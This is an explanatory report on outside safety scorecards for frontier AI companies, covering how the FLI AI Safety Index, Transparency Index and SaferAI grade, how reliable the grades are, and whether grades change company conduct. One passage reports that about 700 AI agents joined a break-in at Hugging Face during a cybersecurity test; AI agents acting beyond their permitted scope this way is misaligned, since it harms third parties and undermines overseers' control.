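# Safety scorecards for frontier AI companies and whether they change what the companies do

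## What the scorecards are and who publishes them

A safety scorecard for AI companies is a published assessment in which an outside body scores several companies on the same criteria, so that readers can compare them. University researchers, nonprofits and one person working without funding have published them since 2023. The latest edition of the best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026. It gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The publishers generally hope that companies will respond to their grades, and this report examines whether companies change their behavior as a result.

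### What there is to grade

Most of the graded companies are frontier developers, which build AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Graders work largely from what these companies publish. Developers often release a model card or system card with a new model, reporting what the model can do, how the company tested it and what risks the tests found. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes system cards as "formal safety and evaluation documents".

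A safety framework is a more general document in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research nonprofit that first proposed such documents, describes how they usually work. The company names a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests its models against the threshold and promises stronger safeguards if a model comes close. These safeguards are tighter security, to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and stricter limits on what users can get the model to do. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a pledge to stop developing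 or deploying a model that reaches the threshold before adequate safeguards are ready. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks then in existence.

Companies wrote these promises, called frameworks, voluntarily. The first appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. No regulator was responsible for checking whether a framework was any good or whether its company was following it. Outsiders began grading to fill that gap before most of the frameworks existed.

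### The main scorecards

The earliest comparison, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, checked six companies' safety policies against 42 practices that the UK government thought frontier developers should follow. The government published the practices on 27 October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the companies released their policies the same day at its request. Fifteen researchers gave each company up to two points per practice, and no company scored above 82% of the possible total. Only Anthropic had a safety framework to show at that point. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which made the group suspect that the government had worded it too loosely. The group wrote that comparisons like theirs could encourage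 a "race to the top". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, hosts the review on its website.

That review was done only once, so it cannot show whether anyone changed afterwards. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which also began in October 2023, has had three editions. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other products.) Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the index, and Berkeley researchers had joined by the third edition. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists an advisory board that includes the economist Daron Acemoglu.

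The Transparency Index grades companies only on openness. It scores each company on 100 indicators, which cover the data, labour and computing power that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* includes an indicator for whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour, the human work of preparing training data. A company earns the point for disclosing these wages, whether they are high or low. The index also covers companies outside the frontier, such as IBM and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest edition on 9 December 2025.

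Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the 2023 review, later started a scorecard alone. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the site as "unincorporated, unfunded" and unaffiliated with anyone. Stein-Perlman listed things that frontier developers ought to do for safety, then graded the developers against the list. In 2025 Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch, announced it in *I made a new safety scorecard*, and added a second site that examined the companies' own tests for dangerous capabilities. Both sites were last updated in September 2025.

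SaferAI, a French nonprofit, focuses on risk management. It released its first ratings in October 2024, and Chow (2024) reported in *TIME* that its founder, Siméon Campos, wanted them to help develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk. Campos told Semafor in July 2025 that the companies at first "weren't even writing down their plans". By then more of them had done so, and SaferAI was grading their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), its fullest account, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries with a longer history of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework can therefore score badly even if it looks thorough compared with those of other AI companies.

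The AI Safety Index has the widest scope of the five. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute's money comes mainly from an endowment that the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave in 2021. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, it takes no donations from AI companies, and no donor has a say in its decisions except Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, one of the graded companies, paid for an early programme of research grants, according to the institute's *Finances* page. The institute also takes positions on AI policy, so it is not a neutral rating agency. The index assesses companies partly on whether they have endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be made safe and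 controllable.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, which covered six companies in its first edition in late 2024, seven in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. The July 2026 edition, still the latest at the start of December 2026, has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collect the evidence, and a panel of outside experts (seven in 2026) assigns the grades.

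The panel grades each company against a fixed standard, regardless of what the other companies do. Readers can also rank the companies by comparing their grades, and a company's grade and rank can change independently. A company that does nothing for six months may keep its D and still drop two places because its competitors improved. A headline about the drop would be accurate, but readers would not learn from it what the company did.

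| Scorecard | Publisher | What it grades | Editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge comparison | Fifteen researchers, several of them from Oxford and Cambridge | Company policies against 42 practices recommended by the UK government | One, in autumn 2023 (6 companies) |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley | Disclosure, on 100 indicators | October 2023 (10 companies), May 2024 (14), December 2025 (13) |
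| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman, unfunded | What developers do to avert catastrophic risks | Launched April 2024, rebuilt 2025, last updated September 2025 |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI, a French nonprofit | Risk management, chiefly as safety frameworks describe it | First ratings October 2024, last updated July 2026 |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit with an endowment | Safety practices in six domains, on 37 indicators | About every six months from late 2024 to July 2026 (6, 7, 8 and 9 companies) |

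The five scorecards are less independent than the table suggests. In its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied, although its own panel does the scoring. For technical safety research, it builds on the list Stein-Perlman kept for AI Lab Watch. So when two scorecards rank the same company first, part of the reason may be that both sets of graders used the same material. Agreement between two separate investigations would be stronger evidence.

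### Model tests, audits and the law

Several other kinds of assessment look like company scorecards but measure different things. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched its own Safety Index. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index measures how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. If it measured only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The firm combines five sets of test questions and gives refusals more weight than helpful answers. One set checks whether refusals hold up when users try common tricks to get around them. For now, the harmful requests in the tests are only ones that nearly everyone would condemn.

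Such a test evaluates a piece of software, not the company that made it. A model might refuse every request for help with a nerve agent even though its company has no safety framework and no protection for employees who raise concerns, and a company with careful procedures may release a model that a determined user can trick. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies need measuring in their own right because they make the decisions that shape the technology. The two kinds of assessment can still overlap. The AI Safety Index counts models' results on several public safety tests within its domain on current harms, so a better-behaved model can raise its company's grade a little.

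An auditor with inside access can read internal records, question staff and check that a test described in a system card took place, but scorecard publishers mostly cannot. They rely on public documents, press reports and what companies choose to tell them. Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire for the July 2026 index. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It does not grade how much companies spend on protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

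The panel for the AI Safety Index receives a summary of the legal rules as context but grades by its own judgement, so a company can comply with all of them and still get a poor mark. For most of the period since 2023 there was little law for a company to break, but that has begun to change. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. New York and Illinois have also passed laws.

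### Disclosure and practice

A scorecard could change a company's disclosure (what it makes public about its models and procedures) without changing its practice (what it does, whether or not it tells anyone), or the reverse. People disagree about whether scorecards work mostly because some have disclosure in mind and others have practice in mind.

Suppose graders mark down an AI company because only its staff can read its whistleblowing policy. If the company posts the policy on its website, it has changed its disclosure but not its practice. Its score will probably rise, but an engineer who wants to report that a colleague skipped a safety test is no better protected. Suppose instead that the company keeps the policy private but starts investigating such reports and disciplines a manager who retaliated against someone for making one. This change in practice makes the engineer safer, but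 the score may well stay the same because no outsider knows about it.

The AI Safety Index uses three indicators for whistleblowing policies: whether the policy is public, how good it is on paper, and whether employees have reason to feel safe using it. A grader can assess the first two by reading a document. For the third, the panel has to rely on past incidents, leaders' behaviour and third-party testimony, which is more limited evidence and takes longer to emerge. This problem is greater for SaferAI's ratings because they assess frameworks, which only state what a company intends to do. Stelling and colleagues also note as a limitation of their study that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do.

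Disclosure can still be useful in itself, because a company's engineers, as well as journalists and courts, can hold it to a policy it has made public. If gaming means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, a company that posts a policy it already had is not gaming a transparency index, because it has become more transparent. The same step could, however, raise its grade on a safety index without making anyone safer.

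A company that changes its practices after a bad grade may be doing so for another reason, such as a new law, a lawsuit or a demand from a large customer. For example, a large developer that publishes its first safety framework today may be responding to an F or obeying a California law, SB 53.

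## How a safety grade is produced and how reliable it is

### The AI Safety Index: averaging a panel's opinions

A company's overall grade in the AI Safety Index is the average of letter grades that experts give after reading files of evidence. The Future of Life Institute chooses the companies and prepares the files. For the July 2026 edition, it checked Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, on 11 April and looked for companies that had released some of the most capable models and were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the leaderboard's top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in research.

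On 20 April the institute emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions about things they rarely disclose, such as how they handle whistleblowers and whether they have financial ties to the outside groups that test their models. Staff collected the replies, along with model cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, until 3 June. They sorted the material into grading sheets for the six domains. The sheets set out what each company had done on each indicator and described the standard for each grade.

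Seven reviewers then read the sheets, though not every reviewer graded every domain. A reviewer gives a company one letter for a whole domain rather than one for each indicator. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so a reviewer who thinks outside testing matters more than bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws) can give it more weight. Each letter has a value on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A and 3.7 for an A− down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains.

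All six domains count equally, although governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each governance indicator would make up 1/24 of the overall score and each information-sharing indicator 1/60. A company's legal structure would then count two and a half times as much as whether it publishes its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives its model.

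The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers agreed. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C or that they split between As and Fs. Reviewers did sometimes disagree. For example, some found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies.

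The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. This probably affects the level of the grades more than the ranking of the companies. David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel less worried about AI might have given every company a higher grade.

### The Transparency Index: counting disclosures

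The Transparency Index relies less on opinion. A company's score is the number of yes-or-no indicators it satisfies, out of 100. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of an adequate disclosure.

Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter for the 2025 edition. Earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of what a model could do, even one as broad as "text generation". A company now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development. Companies can still earn some points for information they do not have. For example, a developer that rents computing power can get the energy-use point by stating that it does not have the figure and naming the supplier that does.

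Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people would agree fairly often even if they guessed. Provisional scores averaged about 31 out of 100, and two scorers who each said yes to a random 31% of the indicators would agree about 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). The team's 89.4% is respectable, at about three-quarters of the way from 57% to perfect agreement.

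High agreement means that two people who read the same evidence usually reach the same answer, but both could give a zero simply because that evidence leaves out a relevant document. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the team compiled reports on the other six. For those six, the team also ran an AI agent to search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information that the team had found on 8. The team checked the agent's findings and added the relevant ones before scoring.

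The companies then received their provisional scores and had a week to respond. On average they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average of 40.69. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The team wants scores to rise this way, because a company that publishes something new in its reply has become more transparent. But the score also depends on how much work a company's staff put into the exchange. Wan and colleagues report that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher.

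### SaferAI: scoring the text of a framework

Stelling and colleagues write that SaferAI scores a company only on its safety framework and ignores its model cards and research papers. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents. It narrowed the scope partly because large companies publish more than small ones, and partly because a research paper may describe something a company did once and then dropped. For instance, Anthropic described a kind of open-ended testing in 2022, but if graders don't find it in the current framework, they can't tell whether the company still does it.

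The 65 criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. One criterion under analysis is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, which might be an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons. Scorers choose from seven marks between 0 and 100%. A framework gets 0 if it leaves the subject out and 50% if it covers the subject with important gaps. Scorers mark down vague wording, so a company that writes "we may consider" pausing development gets a lower mark than one that writes "we will". The group weighted the criteria by its own view of their importance.

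One researcher did the initial scoring under three of the headings and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores. Because only one person did each initial scoring, the process does not produce an agreement rate like that of the Transparency Index. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the group publishes the score, the passage it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anyone who disputes a score can check the passage and reassess it, which is not possible with the confidential grades behind the AI Safety Index.

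The scores range from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined any company's best provisions for each criterion would score 51%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

### How small differences change grades and ranks

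The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 in December 2025 and 2.28 in July 2026. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C. The July table marks the change with a downward arrow, although the score fell by only 0.03 on a scale that runs to 4.3.

A fall of that size need not reflect anything OpenAI did. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, on safety incidents and military use. Two slightly higher marks would also have been enough to keep the C+. For example, if four reviewers graded OpenAI in a domain and two of them had given it a C+ instead of a C, the domain score would have risen by 0.15 and the overall score by 0.025, to just over 2.3.

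The Future of Life Institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its results table but "C+, 2.28" in the paragraph above the table. Under the published boundaries, 2.28 is a C. The institute's web page for the same edition lists a simpler scale with no pluses or minuses, on which A, B, C, D and F are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the institute applied that scale in the same way, Anthropic and OpenAI would both have a C, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would join the companies with an F.

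Ranks can also depend on very small differences in score. Z.ai came fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. The two companies have the same letter grade in every domain except governance, where Alibaba has a D− and Z.ai an F. Z.ai's lead must therefore come from differences in the other domains that are too small to change the letter grade.

Alibaba would probably overtake Z.ai if the institute gave governance more weight. With six equally weighted domains, Z.ai's domain scores add up to about 5.28 and Alibaba's to about 5.22. Counting governance twice would put Alibaba ahead if it led in that domain by more than the 0.06 difference between those totals. Because the published scores are rounded, the true threshold could be as high as 0.12. The results table doesn't show exact governance scores, but Alibaba's D− means at least 0.7 and Z.ai's F means less than 0.7, so a lead of more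 than 0.12 is likely. Dropping governance would widen Z.ai's overall lead. Averaging the six printed letter grades instead of the exact domain scores would put Alibaba first, by 0.68 to 0.57.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a better letter grade than all six other companies in every domain, so no choice of domain weights could move another company above any of them. Readers can therefore trust the division between the top three and the rest much more than the order of fifth and sixth place, or the difference between OpenAI's C and its earlier C+.

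### Where the scorecards disagree

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index, and SaferAI has scored the frameworks of five of them. The table ranks only these companies against one another.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (of 8) | Transparency Index, December 2025 (of 8) | SaferAI's framework scores (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 |
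| Google DeepMind (Google in the Transparency Index) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | not scored |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | not scored |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | not scored |

Anthropic ranks first in every column. (Wan and colleagues give it 43 points in one passage and 46 in others, but it leads these eight either way.) The rankings in the first two columns are fairly similar overall, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

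DeepSeek has the largest gap between the two columns. It earns transparency points for releasing its model weights and for disclosing its training hardware and how long the final training run took. Stanford CRFM gives it 32 points out of 100, which is poor but better than Meta's score. The AI Safety Index mostly covers other topics. DeepSeek has no safety framework and has published no whistleblowing policy, and the panel gave it an F in four of the six domains.

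Google DeepMind ranks above Meta in the AI Safety Index, but Meta leads by one percentage point in SaferAI's scores, 21% to 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to wording. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments to work out how a catastrophe might unfold and to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also looked at what companies did beyond their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's marks are too coarse for a one-point lead to show that Meta's framework is better. But the much larger gap in AI Lab Watch's scores suggests that Meta compares better with Google DeepMind on its framework than on the rest of its safety work.

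Some of the differences also come from timing. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Transparency Index assessed models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, while the AI Safety Index used evidence up to June 2026.

Graders differ much more on marks than on ranks. SaferAI gave Anthropic's earlier safety framework 34%, while the AI Safety Index panel, using SaferAI's indicators, gave a later version a B−. Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause development in the meantime, so the higher mark is unlikely to mean that the new version was far better. The panel evidently applied a less demanding standard than SaferAI, which takes its criteria from older industries. Graders who use a fixed standard still have to decide how demanding it should be.

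### What public evidence leaves out

When a company publishes nothing on a subject, graders cannot tell whether it has bad practices or good ones that it keeps private. In the July 2026 governance grades, for example, Z.ai got an F, although nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. Alibaba Cloud got a D− despite a documented case of retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault. Whistleblowing is only part of the governance domain, so Alibaba may have earned its grade on other points, but a reader who took the grades at face value would think employees were safer speaking up at Alibaba.

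Companies can also draw criticism by being open. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to its internal use of new models. It revealed that outside testers had finished only after its staff were already using the model widely. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they avoided this criticism because they disclosed nothing about it.

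The institute says that it chose indicators on which public evidence shows real differences between companies, and that it uses the survey to fill gaps. Stelling and colleagues chose practices that they think companies ought to document publicly, so in their view a missing commitment is itself a fault. That is a good reason to give the document a low mark, but it doesn't show that the company is careless. They accept that their method may underrate a company with strong internal practices but a sparse framework.

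A company can also break its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing the results of its model evaluations, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company that keeps every promise can still have set its danger threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time. SaferAI's criteria can only test whether a commitment exists, not whether the process behind it works, so that company would still get credit for having a threshold. Stelling and colleagues say that judging the process would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform.

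*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published in 2024 by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, tries to assess quality more directly. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators that spell them out. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptably low if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. The researchers suggested applying the rubric through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts revise their answers after seeing one another's, but did not grade any companies themselves. Stelling and colleagues wrote their 65 narrower criteria partly because they think a criterion such as robustness leaves open what a company would have to do to satisfy it. Narrow criteria are easier to score consistently and show a company what to fix, but they also make it easier to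 score well with a framework that has all the right parts yet would not work.

Safety tests of the models do not rely on a company's word, but they cover only some of the harms AI can cause. One reviewer described the current harms domain as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Standard tests miss problems such as delusions that users develop after long conversations with a chatbot. The institute agrees that its evidence probably understates the harm and advises readers to treat good test results as a minimum.

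Another problem is that two of the AI Safety Index's ten information-sharing indicators concern the institute's own activities. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other records whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. If a reviewer weighs the ten indicators evenly, going from an F to an A on one of them would add 0.4 points to a company's domain score and about 0.07 to its overall score. xAI, which did not answer the 2026 survey, finished 0.05 points short of a D−.

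The survey indicator is defensible because the answers give reviewers evidence they could not otherwise get, and a company that refuses to answer is sharing less information. The indicator on the statement is harder to justify under that heading, because a company could publish everything about its models and still disagree with the institute about whether to ban superintelligence. Reviewers can ignore the indicator, but their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot find out whether they did.

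### Whether a higher grade means safer conduct

Readers can learn little about danger from a grade, even one that every expert agrees on, unless companies with better grades also behave more safely. Stelling and colleagues treat this link as an assumption, writing that companies could make substantial safety gains by adopting one another's best provisions if better frameworks are associated with lower risk.

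The AI Safety Index provides some evidence against relying on documents. Its reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The mismatch was greatest at Meta, which had a reasonable written policy but was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company. More broadly, the institute concluded that the promises of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are an unreliable guide to their conduct.

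In July 2026, the institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. That same month, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

The grade still had some value despite this. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and OpenAI's lead was slight, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also got a C+ in the domain. The six risk assessment indicators cover what a company tests for, how it tests and whether outsiders take part, but not how securely it contains its models during a test. Testing more also creates more opportunities for a test to go wrong, while a company that tests little may never find out that its models are dangerous.

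With nine companies and four editions so far, and serious incidents still fairly rare, there is not enough data to say whether the grades predict incidents. A proper test would compare the grades with later incidents at all the graded companies over several editions, and adjust for how widely people use each company's models. It would also need a record of incidents that did not depend on companies reporting their own.

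### What an auditor could check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with secure access to confidential information verify AI companies' safety claims and compare the companies' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several people who worked on the scorecards are co-authors, including Rishi Bommasani of the Transparency Index, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, and Robert Trager, who was on the panel for the July 2026 AI Safety Index.

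Auditors with this access could read internal records, question staff, examine the inside of a model, and see how a company divides its computing power between projects. They could find out under what conditions the company ran a test and whether it withheld or softened a bad result. They could ask safety team members whether managers had pressed them to approve a release before they were ready. They could also examine models that the company uses internally but has never released, which scorecard publishers may not know about.

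The proposal also weakens SaferAI's argument that companies should simply publish more. Brundage and colleagues agree that companies could disclose more, but point out that some details should stay secret. A full account of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon could help an attacker. An auditor can read such an account in confidence and report whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

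Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular AI system, which is about the best that anyone does at present. At the second level, auditors use more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. The group recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither this level nor the third is feasible yet. Even good findings would go out of date because companies constantly change their models, so the group wants auditors to monitor some things continuously and withdraw conclusions that no longer hold.

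There is already some evidence that inside access changes what companies do. Government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. It is much easier to link these fixes to the testers' findings than to link a company's actions to a published grade.

Audits also have weaknesses. The public might see only a shortened report with the sensitive parts removed, and would have to trust the auditor instead of the company. If the company pays for the audit, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and that a separate body supervise the auditors. An auditor also needs the company's permission, or a law that compels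 the company to cooperate. A scorecard publisher can grade a company without either, as the institute did with Mistral, which never answered its survey.

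## Why a published grade might, or might not, change what a company does

Scorecard publishers cannot order a company to do anything, so they rely on its concern for its reputation. The Future of Life Institute writes that it makes safety practices visible and comparable to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For this pressure to make anyone safer, someone who matters to the company has to see the grade, care about it and be able to act on it. The easiest way for the company to raise its grade also has to be a real safety improvement, because otherwise the pressure will only raise the grade.

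In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) trace a similar chain for laws that make companies publish information, such as calorie counts on menus. Many of these policies fail at some point in the chain. Consumers may not understand the information, or may have no better option. Companies may not understand why their customers are choosing differently, or may respond in ways that leave the risk unchanged.

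### Who could put pressure on a company

A grade can affect a sale only if the buyer checks it before signing, weighs it against price and performance, and has an acceptable alternative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are alternatives to one another, but their overall grades are so close that they give a buyer little reason to switch. The gap between these three and companies such as xAI and Mistral is much wider. But a buyer who chose xAI or Mistral for its price, or Mistral because it is European, might have to give up that advantage to get a better-graded supplier.

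Researchers who are choosing an employer may respond more. Weil and colleagues write that new information has more effect on decisions that people make rarely, with unfamiliar options and several priorities to balance. Choosing a job fits that description. But if a candidate turns down an offer because of a bad grade, the company won't know why unless the candidate explains. Existing staff can ask about a bad grade, and a company that fears losing them has a reason to answer. Investors would respond only if they believed that a low grade predicts something expensive, such as lawsuits or new regulation.

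Lawmakers, unlike the others, can turn an indicator into a legal duty, which also binds companies that don't care about their reputation.

Some pressure could arise without any outsider acting. A rival might copy a provision that earned another company a better mark, or advertise its own lead. Managers might dislike getting a D. Weil and colleagues mention chemical companies that were about to publish their pollution figures and cut toxic pollution before the public or the press had reacted. Inside an AI company, a safety team could cite a low grade when it asks for more staff or more time before a release. The team would need a manager who cared, but it would know which changes would fix a real weakness, which outsiders usually don't.

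With this many channels, someone is fairly likely to press a company about its grade. But the effect of that pressure depends on what the company has to do to raise the grade. If the easiest way is to publish a document, more pressure from customers, staff and investors will mostly lead to more documents.

### Why the cheapest measured item comes first

Suppose a company can raise its grade either by publishing something it has kept private, which earns *w_d* points and takes *c_d* months of staff time, or by improving a practice, which earns *w_p* points and takes *c_p* months. A company that wants only a higher grade will put its effort into whichever earns more points per month, so it will compare *w_d/c_d* with *w_p/c_p*.

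In an invented example, a disclosure adds 0.02 points to a company's score and takes one month of staff time, while an improved practice adds 0.06 points and takes six months. Graders give the practice three times as many points, but in twelve months the company could gain 0.24 points from twelve disclosures or only 0.12 from two improved practices. Improving practices would raise the score faster only if graders gave each one more than 0.12 points, six times as much as a disclosure.

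If graders notice only half of a company's improvements, the company can expect 0.03 points for each instead of 0.06. An improvement that no outsider can see earns no points, whatever weight the publisher meant to give it.

Whether the company responds depends on *v*, the value to it of one full grade point, through benefits such as customers, recruits and goodwill. If a month of staff time costs $50,000, making a disclosure is worthwhile when *v* is above $2.5 million (50,000 ÷ 0.02), and improving a practice is worthwhile when *v* is above $5 million (50,000 ÷ 0.01). If *v* is between these figures, the scorecard will change what the company publishes but not its practices.

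Companies eventually run out of easy things to publish. If only five disclosures are left, a company that values its grade highly enough will make them in five months and then start changing a practice. A scorecard might therefore affect what companies disclose in its early editions and what they do in later ones. Publishers can speed up this shift by removing or tightening indicators that most companies already satisfy.

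Grading can also make a company less safe than it would otherwise have been. Suppose a safety team with twelve months of staff time would have improved two practices, worth 0.12 points, if nobody had been grading it. If managers now tell the team to make the five disclosures first, it has seven months left, which is enough to improve only one practice. The company gets 0.16 points instead of 0.12, but it makes half as many improvements. This doesn't happen if the company hires extra people to deal with the graders.

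*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the general version of this argument. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test results. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which are hard to test. In another example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder doesn't mind a certain amount of work and, for a fixed fee, will divide it as the homeowner wishes. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without care, the homeowner should pay a fixed fee with no bonus.

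That result does not rule out grading AI companies. Graders can observe some practices, and the companies are not on a fixed fee. They have strong commercial reasons to release more capable models quickly, with or without scorecards. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task that is hard to measure either by rewarding it or by restricting the activities that compete with it. Scorecard publishers can only try to reward it, but a government could restrict the competing activities, for example by forbidding a release until certain tests are complete.

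Disclosure and practice can also support each other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best reward for a measured task is proportional to *B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂*. *B₁* and *B₂* are the benefits of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C₁₂* is how much harder extra work on one task becomes as work on the other increases, and *C₂₂* is how quickly extra work on the unmeasured task gets harder. Suppose disclosure is the measured task, with a benefit of 1, practice is the unmeasured task, with a benefit of 4, and *C₂₂* is 2. If the two compete for the same people, so that *C₁₂* is 1, the result is 1 − 2 = −1, and rewarding disclosure does harm. If work on disclosure makes practice easier, so that *C₁₂* is −1, the result is 1 + 2 = 3, and graders should reward disclosure heavily.

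Disclosure and conduct are most closely linked when a company cannot honestly disclose something without doing it. A company cannot publish the results of a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people cause harm, unless it has run one. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had done this for the flagship models it assessed in 2026. In its risk assessment domain, the Institute gives credit for completed tests but not for promises to test, so a company would have to run a trial to get credit for one.

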